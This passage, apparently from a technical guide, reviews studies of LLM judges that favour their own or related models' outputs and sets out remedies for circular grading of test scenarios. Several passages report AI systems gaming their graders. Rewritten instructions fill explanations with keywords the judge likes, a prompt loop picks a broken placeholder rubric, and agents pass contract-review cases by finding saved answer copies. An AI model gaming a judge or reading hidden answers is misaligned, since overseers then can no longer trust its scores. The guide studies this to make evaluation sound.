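Claude 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and the experts all ranked Claude 3's scenarios first, so Claude 3's ranking of its own work does not by itself show bias. The last row of the table gives a better test. If each judge favoured its own scenarios, GPT-4o's average would be better relative to Claude 3's when GPT-4o was the judge than when Claude 3 was. It was 0.08 points worse, so this comparison shows no own-model preference.

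Both judges rated GPT-4o's scenarios more favourably relative to Claude 3's than the experts did, and the Claude 3 judge did so by more. The experts put GPT-4o's scenarios 0.27 points behind Claude 3's, while the GPT-4o judge put them only 0.09 behind, a difference of 0.18 in GPT-4o's favour. For the Claude 3 judge, that difference was 0.26. A team with only the GPT-4o judge and the experts would have taken the 0.18 as evidence that GPT-4o favours itself. Perhaps both models score highly something in GPT-4o's scenarios that the experts didn't value. The experts who read GPT-4o's scenarios may also have been stricter, since each generator had its own raters.

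The result doesn't rule out self-preference in either judge. The figure of 0.08 combines the two judges' preferences, so GPT-4o could score itself too high while Claude 3 scores itself too low, and the two would cancel out. Differences of this size may also be noise in this study. The GPT-4o judge's averages all lie between 4.19 and 4.47 on a scale that stops at 5, which leaves little room for a preference to show.

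### Comparing judges on the same author

With more judges and more models writing answers, the same idea gives a separate estimate for each family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family answered 194 general chatbot prompts, and a judge from every family compared every pair of answers in both orders. That makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family but none of its own, so the study measures family preference.

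In each comparison, the judge has one point to give. The winner gets it, or the two answers share it if the judge calls a tie or picks different winners in the two orders. The average support that judge j gives to author c is then:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

Here b_c is how far above or below average the judges as a group rate author c, and g_jc is the extra support that judge j gives author c. The b values sum to zero across authors, and the g values sum to zero for each judge and for each author. The formula needs no term for lenient judges because every judge has the same number of points to give.

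The obvious way to measure the bias of family f is to compare what its judge gives its own family with what it gives the other three:

P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other authors = 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff)

The factor of 4/3 appears because the b values add up to zero, so the other three authors average −b_f/3, and the same is true of the g values. The trouble is the b_f in the result, since it makes a family that writes good answers look biased. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the author the same and change the judge:

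P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 × g_ff

Every term now concerns the same author, so b_f cancels out. The Qwen judge gave Qwen an average of 0.620 and the other three judges gave it 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The naive method compares the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, so the Qwen judge gave the other three an average of (2 − 0.620) ÷ 3 = 0.460, a difference of 16.0 percentage points. This is more than twice the first figure because Qwen was the strongest author.

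| Author | Support from its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Same author, different judges | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |

Yi has the opposite problem to Qwen because it wrote the weakest answers. Its judge gave those answers about half the points, which made it seem perfectly fair, but the other judges gave them much less. Across the four families, judges' preference for their own family's answers averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. For scale, Awuni and colleagues note that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a ranking of chatbots, though the two figures measure different things.

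This method treats the other judges as the standard. If the Qwen judge were better at recognising good answers, and Qwen's answers deserved more support than the other judges gave them, the method would count the Qwen judge's accuracy as bias. To check for this, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The preference stayed about the same size after the researchers took the human verdicts into account. But the check is rough, because the two people whose verdicts the researchers kept agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

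The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The preference was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average from 6.7 points to 3.7. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. The analysis counted those pairs as ties, which hides any preference in them. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the average was 21.1 points, but Qwen was much more consistent than Gemma, so this figure reflects a different mix of judges and can't serve as a corrected estimate.

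### When a program knows the right answer

Pombal and colleagues avoided the need for a panel of judges by using tasks that a program can check. Their measure starts with the items that an author failed:

false-pass rate = failed items that the judge wrongly passed ÷ all failed items

self ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own work ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work

A lenient judge that passes 30% of every model's failures has a ratio of 1, which means no self-preference. A second version of the ratio has the failures of other models in the judge's family in the numerator and leaves out the judge's own.

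Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The same models then judged whether each program would pass each of the benchmark's unit tests, and running the programs gave the right answers. Here are six of the judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Self ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
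| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 had both the best accuracy and the worst ratio. A ratio doesn't show how large the two rates are, since 2% against 0.1% gives the same ratio of 20 as 40% against 2%. The first judge would be almost harmless, but GPT-5 was close to the second, wrongly passing 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed.

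Its accuracy stayed high because those 337 cases were a tiny part of the roughly 70,000 verdicts each judge gave, and the 128 mistakes were less than 0.2% of that total. GPT-5's programs actually passed 94.2% of the tests, and the 128 false passes would raise that score by only 2.2 percentage points. A team that wanted to know which model writes the best code might accept that error, but a team relying on GPT-5 to find the faults in GPT-5's code would miss more than a third of them.

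The ratio can also make a judge look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 1.8 was lower than GPT-5's, but it still passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of other models'. Gemma showed almost no favouritism, but it passed half of its own failures and half of other models'. Teams should report the pass rates for a judge's own failures and for other models' failures alongside the ratio.

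GPT-5's failures may simply have been harder to spot. Strong programmers tend to make subtle mistakes, and the study confirms that better models' failures were in programs that all 12 judges found harder to assess. To check this explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by difficulty. In the three harder of the four groups in their main comparison, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15, and in the easiest group it passed none of its own failures. When they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty seems to explain only part of the figure of 20.

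GPT-5 had a family ratio of 11.9, which means it passed about 22% of the failures of GPT-OSS 120B, the only other model from its family in the study. A team that switched between GPT-5 and a related judge would have kept much of this favouritism.

The effect was much smaller on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Self ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it was based on seven false passes among 32 failures. Two fewer false passes would have lowered it to 1.05.

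On IFEval, judges that compared two answers side by side favoured their own work considerably more than judges that answered yes/no items or gave an overall score. This is one more reason to use yes/no items for coverage and fault detection. Asking about one item per call produced slightly more favouritism than asking about all the items together.

More reasoning didn't improve the ratio. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was between 1.5 and 1.7 at low, medium and high effort. Switching Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default to any of those levels raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. A judge's ratio can get worse as its accuracy improves if its mistakes on other models' work fall faster than its mistakes on its own work.

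### When no program can check the answer

No program can check specificity or most of the other qualities that people ask judges to score. For HealthBench, which has 48,562 yes/no items about medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. They then calculated how far each judge's scores differed from this reference, after allowing for the judge's general leniency.

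The two largest self-favouring shifts came from Gemma 3 4B, which scored itself nearly 11 points above the reference on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5, which scored itself 4.6 points above it. Five of the 12 judges scored themselves below the reference, by up to 2.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated judge, also scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.9 points.

Self ratios on HealthBench ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. Ratios near 1 depend heavily on the comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio was 0.90 against all unrelated models but 1.13 against models that scored about as well as it did, while the same change lowered Qwen 3 235B's ratio from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-OSS 120B had a ratio of 1.00, but it was one of the five judges whose votes determined what counted as a mistake. Without its vote, its ratio was 1.30. GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1 in every version.

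#### Using human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's scores as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained raters scored each answer on the same six qualities. The researchers then fitted a regression, which finds the values that make this formula match the judges' scores as closely as possible:

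judge's score = strictness + slope × human score + own bonus + family bonus

Because of the strictness term, a judge that scores every model generously doesn't count as biased. The slope allows for a judge that uses less of the scale than people do. The own bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from other models in its family. In one of the paper's examples, the slope is 0.8 and the own bonus is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

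GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others'. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so even a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

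Noise in the human scores could produce some of this pattern. If the scores capture only part of the real difference between strong and weak answers, the formula counts the rest as bias, so a strong model will seem to favour itself and a weak one will seem too self-critical. The human scores were noisy on some qualities, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the bias estimates. When they removed the answers of the two weakest models, the estimates shrank slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. Noise is a less likely explanation for the family bonus, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2, a much weaker model.

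#### Using ranks

Newer models show the bias too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The main measure keeps the answer the same and compares judges:

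rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured themselves, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bias didn't follow the quality of the answers, but ranking judges by the size of their bias can mislead, because a model with very good answers can't move them up much. The published averages imply that the other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Claude Opus 5 could raise them by only about one place. It raised them by 0.97, which is the fourth-largest bias in the study and nearly the largest this measure could have recorded for it.

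The study's two secondary measures show how other methods go wrong. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This could happen if Terra scores every model's answers strictly, because the score comparison doesn't adjust for strictness.

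Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average mixes a judge's own answer with its relative's. If every judge and answer has equal weight, the two published averages imply roughly that judges raised their own answers by about 1.4 places and their relatives' by about 1.2, compared with judges from other families. On these figures, replacing a judge with another model from its family would remove very little of the bias.

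The rubric barely changed the bias, which was 1.22 places with the five criteria and 1.26 without them on a sample of 100 questions. As in Soumik's comparison, the criteria were general, so this is weak evidence against a rubric with specific items. The judges didn't have to follow their own scores when they ranked the answers. The study shows that putting criteria in the prompt isn't enough to remove the bias, but it doesn't test a grader in which code adds up yes/no verdicts. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures bias only against the rankings of other judges.

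#### Using pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to test judges on pairs of answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its answers. Subtracting the baseline removes the effects of answer order and the judge's general style preferences.

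A judge that chose at random would look perfectly fair on this test. The researchers therefore first gave each model 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and kept only the models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time.

The main result is that more capable models were often no less biased, and on some measures of ability they were more biased. This fits the other studies. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and had the highest self ratio, and in the regression study GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a bias that weaker Claude models lacked. Using a stronger judge should reduce ordinary mistakes, but there is little reason to expect it to remove favouritism.

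The method depends on the paired answers being equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When three people sorted deliberately difficult examples into groups of equal quality, the method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. The scoring models may also favour their own families. If GPT-5 overrates answers by other OpenAI models, some that are scored as equal will actually be weaker, and an OpenAI judge that chooses them half the time will look fairer than it is.

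### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

One explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then calculated the self ratio separately for outputs the judge identified as its own and those it didn't. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its other programs. The difference was in the same direction but smaller on the other two benchmarks.

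Recognition may not be the cause, however. A model will more easily recognise a program that is typical of its own output, but it may also be more likely to accept such a program as correct. If recognition drove the bias, naming the model that wrote each program should have made it worse. When Ansari and colleagues tried this on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. But Chae and colleagues found that a label such as "your own selection" raised scores even when it was false. The results may differ because a model told that an answer is by "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not identify that name as its own. Removing labels is still sensible, but most of the bias remains without them.

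A second explanation is familiarity, which could lead a judge to favour its relatives' text without knowing who wrote it. The probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens show how predictable the text is to that model. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text by a judge's relatives and −1.38 for other text. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so the relatives' wording was about twice as predictable to the judges.

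The researchers then tested how much of the family preference is associated with predictability. Their regression gave a same-family coefficient of 0.299, meaning the odds of supporting an answer were about 35% higher when the judge and the answer came from the same model family. When they added predictability to the regression, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or 12% higher odds.

The regression doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Models in one family may learn from similar data what a good answer looks like, which would make one model's text both more predictable and more appealing to another without one causing the other. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Testing for causation would require an experiment that makes the same answer more or less predictable without changing its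 quality, which Awuni and colleagues haven't run.

Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. They took the quarter of texts that were most predictable to each judge and compared the judge's own outputs with other models' outputs within it. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the self ratio in that quarter should be 1. It was 1.48 on the coding problems, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within that quarter. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which uses three other models' verdicts as its standard, found that answer style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training both affect the bias. This finding is compatible with either explanation.

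A third possibility is that a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program, as with the misread daily limit in the cash-machine example. It will then pass its own faulty program but correctly reject one in which another model made a different mistake, even if it has no preference for any kind of text. The false-pass ratio counts this as self-preference, and the result for a user is the same. The remedy may differ, though, because rewriting the text in a neutral style could make it less familiar to the judge but wouldn't correct a misunderstanding.

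The same could happen with the reset scenarios. A model that treats any expired link as enough to expose a wrong time limit will choose 72 hours when it writes scenario 3, then credit the scenario with catching the 48-hour fault. An unrelated judge might make that mistake too, but the generator's own model already made it when it chose 72 hours.

### Measuring the bias on test scenarios

Of these studies, only Rathnayake and colleagues' scored test scenarios, and its averages show no own-model preference in two models that are now old. Among the other studies, the coding results are the closest to fault detection, because the judge has to work out whether a program would pass a test. IFEval's checkable instructions somewhat resemble coverage items. Specificity is more like the qualities in the chatbot and medical studies, where judges disagree more about what is good.

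The size of the bias is unlikely to carry over from one task to another, since it varied widely even for the same model. GPT-5's self ratio was 20.2 on code, 1.54 on medical conversations and 1.47 on simple instructions. Llama 4 Maverick favoured itself on code but was biased against itself on medical conversations. A team therefore has to measure its judge's bias on its own scenarios.

For fault detection, a team that has already run its tests against planted faults can calculate the false-pass ratio without running anything else, provided that several generators wrote the tests. Suppose the judge's own model wrote sets that missed 150 faults, and the judge credited them with catching 45 of those. Two unrelated generators also missed 150 faults each, and the judge credited them with 45 in total:

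- own false-pass rate = 45 ÷ 150 = 30%
- unrelated false-pass rate = 45 ÷ 300 = 15%
- self ratio = 30% ÷ 15% = 2

With these numbers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.9. The range would be wider if many of the missed faults came from the same few sets, because the judge's mistakes on one set are likely to be related. With 30 missed faults per generator, the range would run from below 1 to above 4, and the team couldn't tell whether the judge was biased.

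For specificity, the team needs at least two generators and a judge from each one's family. Both judges score the same scenarios, and the calculation follows the last row of the first table:

combined preference = (A's scenarios − B's scenarios, judged by A) − (A's scenarios − B's scenarios, judged by B)

If judge A gives its own model's scenarios 4.2 and model B's 3.8, while judge B gives them 3.9 and 4.0 respectively, the judges' preferences for A's scenarios differ by 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5 points. Neither judge's strictness affects this figure, because each subtraction uses only one judge's scores. The figure doesn't show which judge favours its own family, so a team that gets a large value should add a judge from a third family. If that judge also scores A's scenarios 0.4 points higher than B's, judge B is more likely to be the biased one.

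## Keeping the grading from becoming circular

A judge that shows no favouritism can still give a poor set of scenarios a perfect score. Suppose a team has the generator write the obligations, faults and scenarios for the password-reset requirement. The model takes "only for the account that requested it" to mean that the email goes to the right person, so it lists four obligations instead of five and three faults instead of four. Its scenarios cover a new link, a used link, a 25-hour-old link and an unknown address. Neither the lists nor the scenarios include using Ana's link on Ben's account.

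| Lists written by | Coverage | Fault detection |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| The product owner, tester and developers | 4/5 | 3/4 |

An unrelated judge working from the generator's lists would also return 4/4 and 3/3, and all seven of its verdicts would be correct. Running the tests wouldn't reveal the gap if the programmer planted only the faults on the generator's list. The rule that rejects any set without obligation 4 wouldn't help either, because that obligation isn't on the list.

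### Where one source can enter twice

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a summary of a 2026 workshop paper on search systems, gives an extreme case. If researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, then BM25 gets a perfect score however well or badly it works. In scenario grading the overlap is usually partial, and it can arise at several points:

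| What the generator or a relative also supplies | How the reset scores could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Obligations and faults | A case missing from the scenarios is missing from the lists too. |
| Reference answer | The reference scenario uses a 72-hour-old link, so the judge accepts 72 hours as a good test of the limit. |
| Labels for checking the judge | The labels credit the 72-hour link with catching the 48-hour fault, so a judge that makes the same mistake looks accurate. |
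| Verdicts | The judge repeats a mistake that the generator made. |
| The generator's training data | The generator has learned a style that the judge prefers. |
| Feedback for revisions | The generator changes its wording until the judge approves, and the tests stay the same. |

In part of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) checked a judge of code quality on 54 directories of source code, but senior engineers had scored only 15 of them. Wahi tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to label the other 39. The alternative was to have no benchmark, but Wahi warns that for most of the directories the study measures agreement with a model.

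With that split, a judge that matched all 39 model-made labels but only five of the 15 human ones would agree with 81% of the labels overall and 33% of the human ones. A team with labels from both sources should report the two figures separately. The 0.3-point margin may also be optimistic, because it comes from the same directories that Wahi used for tuning. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of the labels on those directories, but only 51.9% of the labels on all 54.

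### Preference leakage

A generator can resemble the judge even when different companies made them, because developers often train models on other models' output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave the resulting bias its name. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model that was trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model, meaning one in the same family, one built from the judge, or one trained on the judge's output.

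The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models acted as judges, comparing these "students" on two chatbot benchmarks. For each student in a pair, the calculation is:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

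The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so the excess is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. Gemini's student has the same figures in reverse, so the score for the pair is also 20%. These are the measured scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

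| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two judges were equally biased, 27.9% would mean that each gave about 64% of the wins to its own student and 36% to the other judge's student.

GPT-4o and Llama could both be biased despite the near-zero scores in the last row. The measure compares the two judges only with each other, so the score would also be close to zero if both favored the same style. The main experiment has no human verdicts that could show whether they did.

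Leakage was worst in the smallest student models and grew with the share of training text that came from the related model. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn surface features such as format. The judges had trouble recognising their students' writing. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, which suggests that when test scenarios are graded, specificity scores are more at risk than coverage scores. However, the experiment used chatbot answers and models that are now old.

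A team recreates this experiment if it trains a small generator on GPT-written scenarios and then uses the same GPT model as its judge. If it buys a ready-made generator instead, it often can't find out whether the generator was trained on the judge's output, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Revising until the judge approves

Many pipelines send the judge's objections back to the generator and ask for a better version. This can produce real improvements. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that search systems with a built-in judge also do better when people assess the results. But every round gives the generator more information about what the judge accepts, and rewording a test to satisfy the judge may be easier than fixing it.

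Suppose the judge correctly answers NO for the 48-hour fault. The generator then renames scenario 3 "Checking the exact 24-hour limit" but leaves the link at 72 hours. If the judge now answers YES, the score has risen even though the tests haven't changed. A script that removes titles before judging would prevent them from affecting the score.

Wahi saw the same thing in a system that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the rewritten instructions made the agent start every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

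Another loop, meant to improve a judge's prompt, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The parser then couldn't read the judge's replies, so it gave every item the default score of 3 out of 5. These scores were slightly closer to the human scores than the original judge's were (an average error of 0.92 versus 0.96), so the loop selected the prompt with the placeholder as the best version.

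Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, ran a feedback loop on a much larger scale to write English questions for schools. A commercial language-model evaluator scored the questions, and the pipeline put the evaluator's verdicts into later prompts as good examples, bad examples and correction rules. By the final run, the pipeline had 44,844 correction rules. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 9,074 questions, and the evaluator passed 97.8% of them.

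The researchers also had three models from other companies score a sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The table shows the share of questions accepted, out of about 100 of each type.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator used in the loop | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 99% |

After adjustment for how rare failures were in the full run, the outside judges' agreement with the evaluator had a kappa of only about 0.13, and they agreed no better with one another. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini rejected a fill-in question that the evaluator had passed, the usual reason was that the answer key left out a correct answer, which is the same kind of error as a missing obligation.

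The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the loop, because the outside judges used a different rubric and didn't

score a comparison set of questions written before the loop began. No people scored the questions either, so it's unclear which judge is most accurate. The 97.8% is the share of questions accepted by one evaluator, after a long process of finding out what that evaluator accepts.

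Teams often guard against circular grading by keeping some cases out of the loop. Held-out cases show whether the generator has memorised particular cases, but not whether it has adapted to the judge. On Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the loop and 10.5 points on the 19 held back. A language model judged both groups, so a trick that worked on the judge could have raised both figures. The final check therefore needs human judges, or at least a judge whose verdicts weren't used in the revisions.

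Wahi also recommends including a case that no honest agent can pass. One such case, originally a mistake in the data, exposed agents that had found saved copies of the answers. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contract reviews, but only 68.1% when they had no access to files. A generator with access to a team's files could find the team's fault list in the same way, so the team should store the list where the generator can't read it.

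For the reset rubric, the impossible item could be the change from 24 hours to 1,440 minutes, which no test can catch. The team should leave it out of the score and treat any YES as a sign that the judge is giving credit without tracing the fault.

### Lists from people and documents

It is most important to keep the lists of obligations separate from the scenarios, because changing the judge cannot restore an obligation that is missing from a list. People should write their lists before they see the scenarios or any list from a model, since omissions are harder to notice after reading a plausible list. A model can then propose additions, with a note of where each one came from.

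Two lists written separately also give a rough idea of what both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (faults on list 1 × faults on list 2) ÷ faults on both lists

If developers list eight faults, a model lists ten, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. The two lists contain 13 different faults, so about three may still be missing. If the developers and the model overlook the same kinds of fault, the true total will be higher.

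Documents can also expose some gaps. In the reset example, each obligation should quote the part of the requirement it comes from, so that a reviewer can see that no obligation covers "only for the account that requested it". This works only for behaviour that someone has written down, so records of past bugs are useful for the fault list.

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested lists of questions that models had drawn from documents. A good report on the topic should answer these questions, so they are similar to obligations. The researchers used the lists to score 59 report-writing systems, then compared the ranking with one based on human-written lists, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 0.319 when Llama 3.3 did.

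Ten of the systems used a Llama-based method that plans a report around such questions, and the Llama lists inflated their scores. According to the paper, combining lists grounded in documents with a different model family avoided this problem. But the Llama lists had the same grounding, so grounding alone wasn't enough. Claude may also have written better questions.

The advantage was smaller against a ranking in which people wrote the lists and scored the reports. Both models' lists had a tau of 0.505 against that ranking, although Claude's did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems. Human-written lists with the same automatic scoring reached 0.578, so they were still the best option when people had time to write them.

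### Another judge, or several

Choosing a judge from another model family removes most direct favouritism, which can be large or almost absent depending on the model and task. The judge still isn't fully independent, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and one may have been trained on the other's output. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore warns against treating agreement between a judge and the model it scores as independent verification.

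A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote from five judges, one from each family in their study, and recalculated the self ratio. For the panel, this compares how often it wrongly passed one member's failures with how often it passed unrelated models' failures. These are the results on the coding problems:

| Panel member | Member judging alone | Panel's majority vote |
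|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Some of the remaining gap is probably there because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. On the simple instructions in IFEval, where the ratios were already low, none of the individual reductions was statistically significant.

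Panels also fail when their members make the same mistakes. The researchers looked at coding tests that every model's program had failed, so the correct verdict was always "fail". On these items, judges can agree more often than chance predicts only by wrongly passing the same ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, was 0.154 on the coding items and 0.308 on the equivalent IFEval items.

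Even modest overlap in the judges' errors limits how much a panel can improve grading. The next table shows how often the majority would be wrong if each judge missed 20% of the faulty items.

| Judges' mistakes | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half shared by every judge | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, no number of judges can bring the error below 10%.

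It isn't clear which judges make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues credit accurate members and, to a lesser extent, a mix of model families. But in their regression over 2,497 possible panels, higher accuracy was associated with more self-preference. The regression also used the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the ratio for the panel's vote, so it can't show what makes voting work. Self-preference fell when the researchers removed the items on which judges disagreed most. This finding is more useful because a scenario team can send those items to a person.

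### Hidden authorship and outside audits

Removing the generator's name and converting the scenarios to plain Gherkin, as described earlier, takes very little effort. But some of the writing style remains after both steps, and preference leakage reaches the judge through style. Neither step corrects a badly chosen 72-hour link, either.

Having another company's model check the verdicts is a cheap way to find ones the two models disagree on. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this for tests that check a general rule on many generated inputs. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 500 of them by the kind of check they made and the source of the rule, such as documentation or code. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 100 of the 500 without seeing Claude's labels.

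The two models agreed on the kind of check for 82 tests (kappa 0.72) and on the source for 75 (kappa 0.49). One of the researchers settled the 25 disputes about sources, siding with Claude in 21 and Gemini in four. The audit therefore corrected four of the 100 source labels. If the other 400 tests have a similar error rate, about 16 more source labels are wrong.

That estimate leaves out mistakes that both models made. Naziri and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement shows consistency, not correctness. A team that copies this design should have a person read some of the items the models agree on, as well as those they disagree on.

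The same study also used two measures that don't need a model as a judge: branch coverage and the number of previously unreported bugs that the software's maintainers confirmed, which reached 65. The maintainers' confirmation doesn't depend on whether a test matches a model's preferences. But the count may miss real bugs, because maintainers are slow to reply and a Claude agent had already discarded failures that it considered false alarms. Before release, a team can also run the tests against planted faults, as long as the test generator didn't choose those faults.

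### When the related judge is better

These remedies can make the scores worse if the outside judge is weak. In the coding study, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick each passed more than half of unrelated models' failures, a higher rate than GPT-5's on its own failures. Replacing GPT-5 with either would remove the favouritism but probably let more faults through. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 17%, looks like a more promising replacement. In the study of school questions, Qwen3 came from a different company than the generator, but it accepted 99.7% of the main sample and rejected only 8.3% of the questions that the evaluator had rejected.

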